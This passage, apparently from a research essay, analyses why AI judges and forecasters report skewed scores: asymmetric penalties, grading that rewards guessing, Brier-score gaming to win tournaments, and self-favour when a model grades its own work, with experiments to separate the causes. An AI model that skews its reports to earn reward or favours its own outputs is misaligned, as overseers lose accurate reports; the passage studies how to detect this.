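Such a test can also be too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the conclusions of GPT-4o and Claude with those implied by their stated priors and likelihoods, and reported that both performed the task accurately. But in one of its studies, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the conclusion certain under any prior that doesn't rule it out, so these answers can't show whether a model uses its prior properly.

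### When skewed reports pay

A report can differ from a belief because a different report earns more. Suppose each point too low costs u and each point too high costs o. Raising a report slightly helps if the true score is above it and hurts if the true score is below it. The best report is where the two balance:

u × P(truth is above the report) = o × P(truth is below the report)

This gives P(truth is below the report) = u ÷ (u + o). If the penalty for being too low is 2.65 times the penalty for being too high, the best report has a 73% chance of being above the true score. For model A, whose uncertainty after seeing the signal has a standard deviation of 8.3 points, that report is 5 points above its usual estimate.

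The economists Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann developed tests that allow for such penalties by estimating the asymmetry and checking whether the forecasts are rational given it. But if the asymmetry is free to vary, it can always account for a constant offset like C's. Changing the quality of the evidence helps distinguish the three explanations for C's extra 5 points, because they then make different predictions.

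| Typical signal error | Prior mean of 76 | Low guesses cost 2.65 times as much | Fixed self-favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +1.6 | +2.9 | +5 |
| 10 points | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 20 points | +10.4 | +7.2 | +5 |

These errors are averaged over all tests and assume the judge knows how noisy its signal is. When the evidence is good, a mistaken prior matters less because the judge relies less on the prior, and an asymmetric penalty matters less because the judge needs a smaller safety margin. Fixed self-favour doesn't depend on the evidence, although a real bias might grow when there is more room for doubt.

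Grading can reward skewed reports too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that many tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, answering raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is only 10%. A model trained this way may give answers to which it assigns a low probability, so the fact that it answered is poor evidence of its confidence.

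Subtracting points for wrong answers can fix this. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points.

Even a scoring rule that rewards honesty can fail when people care about winning. In the geopolitical tournament, forecasters knew that organisers would judge them by Brier score. Suppose someone believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. This worsens her expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0495. But 95% of the time, the event doesn't happen, and her score is 0.000025 instead of 0.0025. Many small gains like this could put her in first place.

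Satopää and colleagues suggest that this temptation explains why the best forecasters became more biased in the last days before questions closed, but they can't confirm the motive. Organisers could test this by paying some forecasters for their own accuracy and others only for coming first, while giving both groups the same information.

### Interventions that separate the causes

Changing one part of the situation at a time shows more than collecting further reports under the same conditions.

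| Change | Rational shrinkage predicts | Genuine bias predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply missing evidence | Reports move closer to the truth, and any self-other gap caused by unequal evidence narrows | An average error remains over the usual mix of cases | Supply the evidence routinely if it helps; otherwise correct the reports or retrain the model |
| Supply a track record | Reports shift if the record shows that the prior was wrong | Reports stay skewed despite a clear record | Include the record in the prompt, or subtract the known error |
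| Change the scoring | Reports stay the same under any rule that rewards honesty | Reports stay the same if the belief itself is biased, but change if the old rule rewarded skewed reports | Reward accurate probabilities |
| Change the question mix | Errors run in opposite directions on hard and easy questions and cancel over the usual mix | An average error remains over the usual mix | Tell the model the mix, and subtract any error that remains |
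| Swap the subject | Reports stay the same if the evidence and prior are the same | Reports favour one subject | Hide the author, or use another judge |

Suppose researchers give models A and C a second impression of each test, as noisy as the first but with independent errors. On tests with a true score of 90, A's average estimate rises from 80.8 to 84.5 and C's from 85.8 to 89.5. C's average is now nearly correct on these tests, but across all tests C still overestimates by an average of 5 points. If a mistaken prior had caused this overall error, the second impression would have reduced it to about 3 points.

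Extra information may also fail to help because the model uses it badly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that giving models details about how the series worked sometimes made their forecasts worse, while an earlier study found that such details made no difference to people's forecasts. Correct information can't worsen a rational judge's forecasts on average, so the models must have mishandled it. The remedy would be to present or process the information better rather than simply add more.

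Turtel and colleagues trained models with five scoring rules that all reward honest probabilities, so a rational forecaster with fixed beliefs would report the same number under each. The trained models differed because a rule used in training also affects what a model learns from a limited number of examples. To test whether an existing model reports probabilities that differ from its beliefs, researchers should therefore leave the model unchanged and vary only the scoring rule in the prompt.

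A biased judge's errors can also vary in size with the question mix. If models A and C both use a prior of 60 for easy and hard tests, A overestimates by 3.7 points on hard tests and underestimates by 3.7 on easy ones, so its errors cancel. C overestimates by 8.7 points on hard tests and by 1.3 on easy ones. Averaging C's two errors gives its extra 5 points, as long as the mix of tests matches the prior. If researchers sort questions by how many answers were right, luck also affects the comparison, so they need a simulated rational forecaster like the one Dorst used.

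Changing whom a judgement is about gives the most direct evidence of self-favour. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) gave 656 students an IQ test and asked them how likely they were to be in the top half. The students then received four signals about which half they were in, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and revised their estimate after each one. Because the researchers measured each student's prior and set the accuracy of the signals, they could calculate the revisions Bayes' rule required.

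The students changed their beliefs only 35% as much as they should have. After a positive signal, someone at 50% should move to 75% but would move only to about 59%. The students also reacted about 15% more to good news than to bad. Two positive and two negative signals should cancel out, but students who received them ended up more confident than they began.

Under-reaction could be rational if the students doubted that the signals were 75% accurate. Mobius and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a robot's performance in place of the student's own. The signals had the same structure, but the updates were much closer to Bayes' rule. General distrust of such signals or trouble with the arithmetic should have affected both versions, so a large part of the error came from judging oneself. High scorers on the IQ test made the same errors as low scorers, which is further evidence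 that poor reasoning was not the main cause.

For language models, the corresponding experiment is a matched control in which researchers present the same answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as someone else's. A full version would also give the model signals of known accuracy, so that researchers could check whether it reacts more to good news about itself than to bad news.

### When experience doesn't correct confidence

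A track record doesn't always remove misplaced confidence. Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people solve word puzzles. After nine easy rounds, those who had passed could stop and keep €10 or try a harder level, which paid €14 for success and €4 for failure. They needed at least a 60% chance of success for continuing to pay off, leaving aside the option of a third level.

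Of the 102 people in the lowest third for ability who passed the easy rounds, 54% continued. Only five completed the harder level. Experience limited the participants' overconfidence, but didn't eliminate it. They may have stayed overconfident partly because their record came from easier puzzles, so it was a poor guide to the harder level.

Lemoine shows that misplaced confidence can last even when people learn rationally from relevant feedback. In his model, the result of a task depends on effort, ability and luck:

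result = effort × ability + luck

People with more confidence in their ability try harder. If luck matters about equally at every level of effort, trying harder makes the result a clearer signal of ability. Overconfident people then learn of their mistake faster than underconfident people do.

Suppose everyone's true ability is 10 and their first estimates are correct. Good luck on the first task raises half of the estimates to 12, and bad luck lowers the rest to 8. On the next task, the first group tries harder, so its results should get a weight of 0.5, while the second group's should get only 0.25. In both groups, the new results indicate an ability of 10 on average, so the estimates move to 11 and 8.5. The overall average is now 9.75, which is slightly underconfident.

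If trying harder adds enough luck to make the signal less clear, the weights reverse, the estimates move to 11.5 and 9, and the group becomes overconfident on average. In Lemoine's model, these errors shrink with experience but disappear only with infinite data.

Lemoine's result is consistent with the rule that a correct prior produces no average error. In the example, everyone has the same true ability but is unsure what it is, so their prior is wider than the real spread of abilities. If they shared a prior with the right average and spread, their errors would cancel across the group. The result therefore depends on a mismatch between people's priors and the population, but it doesn't require anyone to misuse evidence.

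Lemoine applies this to long-haul truck drivers, who on average overestimate how many miles they will drive in the coming week. Earlier researchers found that the drivers learned slowly and concluded that the drivers overestimated how much their results varied by chance. But slow learning could be rational if the more confident drivers try harder and trying harder makes their results more variable.

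Something similar could happen to an AI agent that chooses its own tasks. If it attempts only tasks it expects to complete, it will discover when it was too confident but rarely when it was too cautious. Researchers can check for this by assigning tasks at random and telling the agent every result equally clearly. If the average error then fades, unequal feedback was probably sustaining it. If the error persists after the agent has seen enough results to correct its prior, genuine bias becomes a better explanation.
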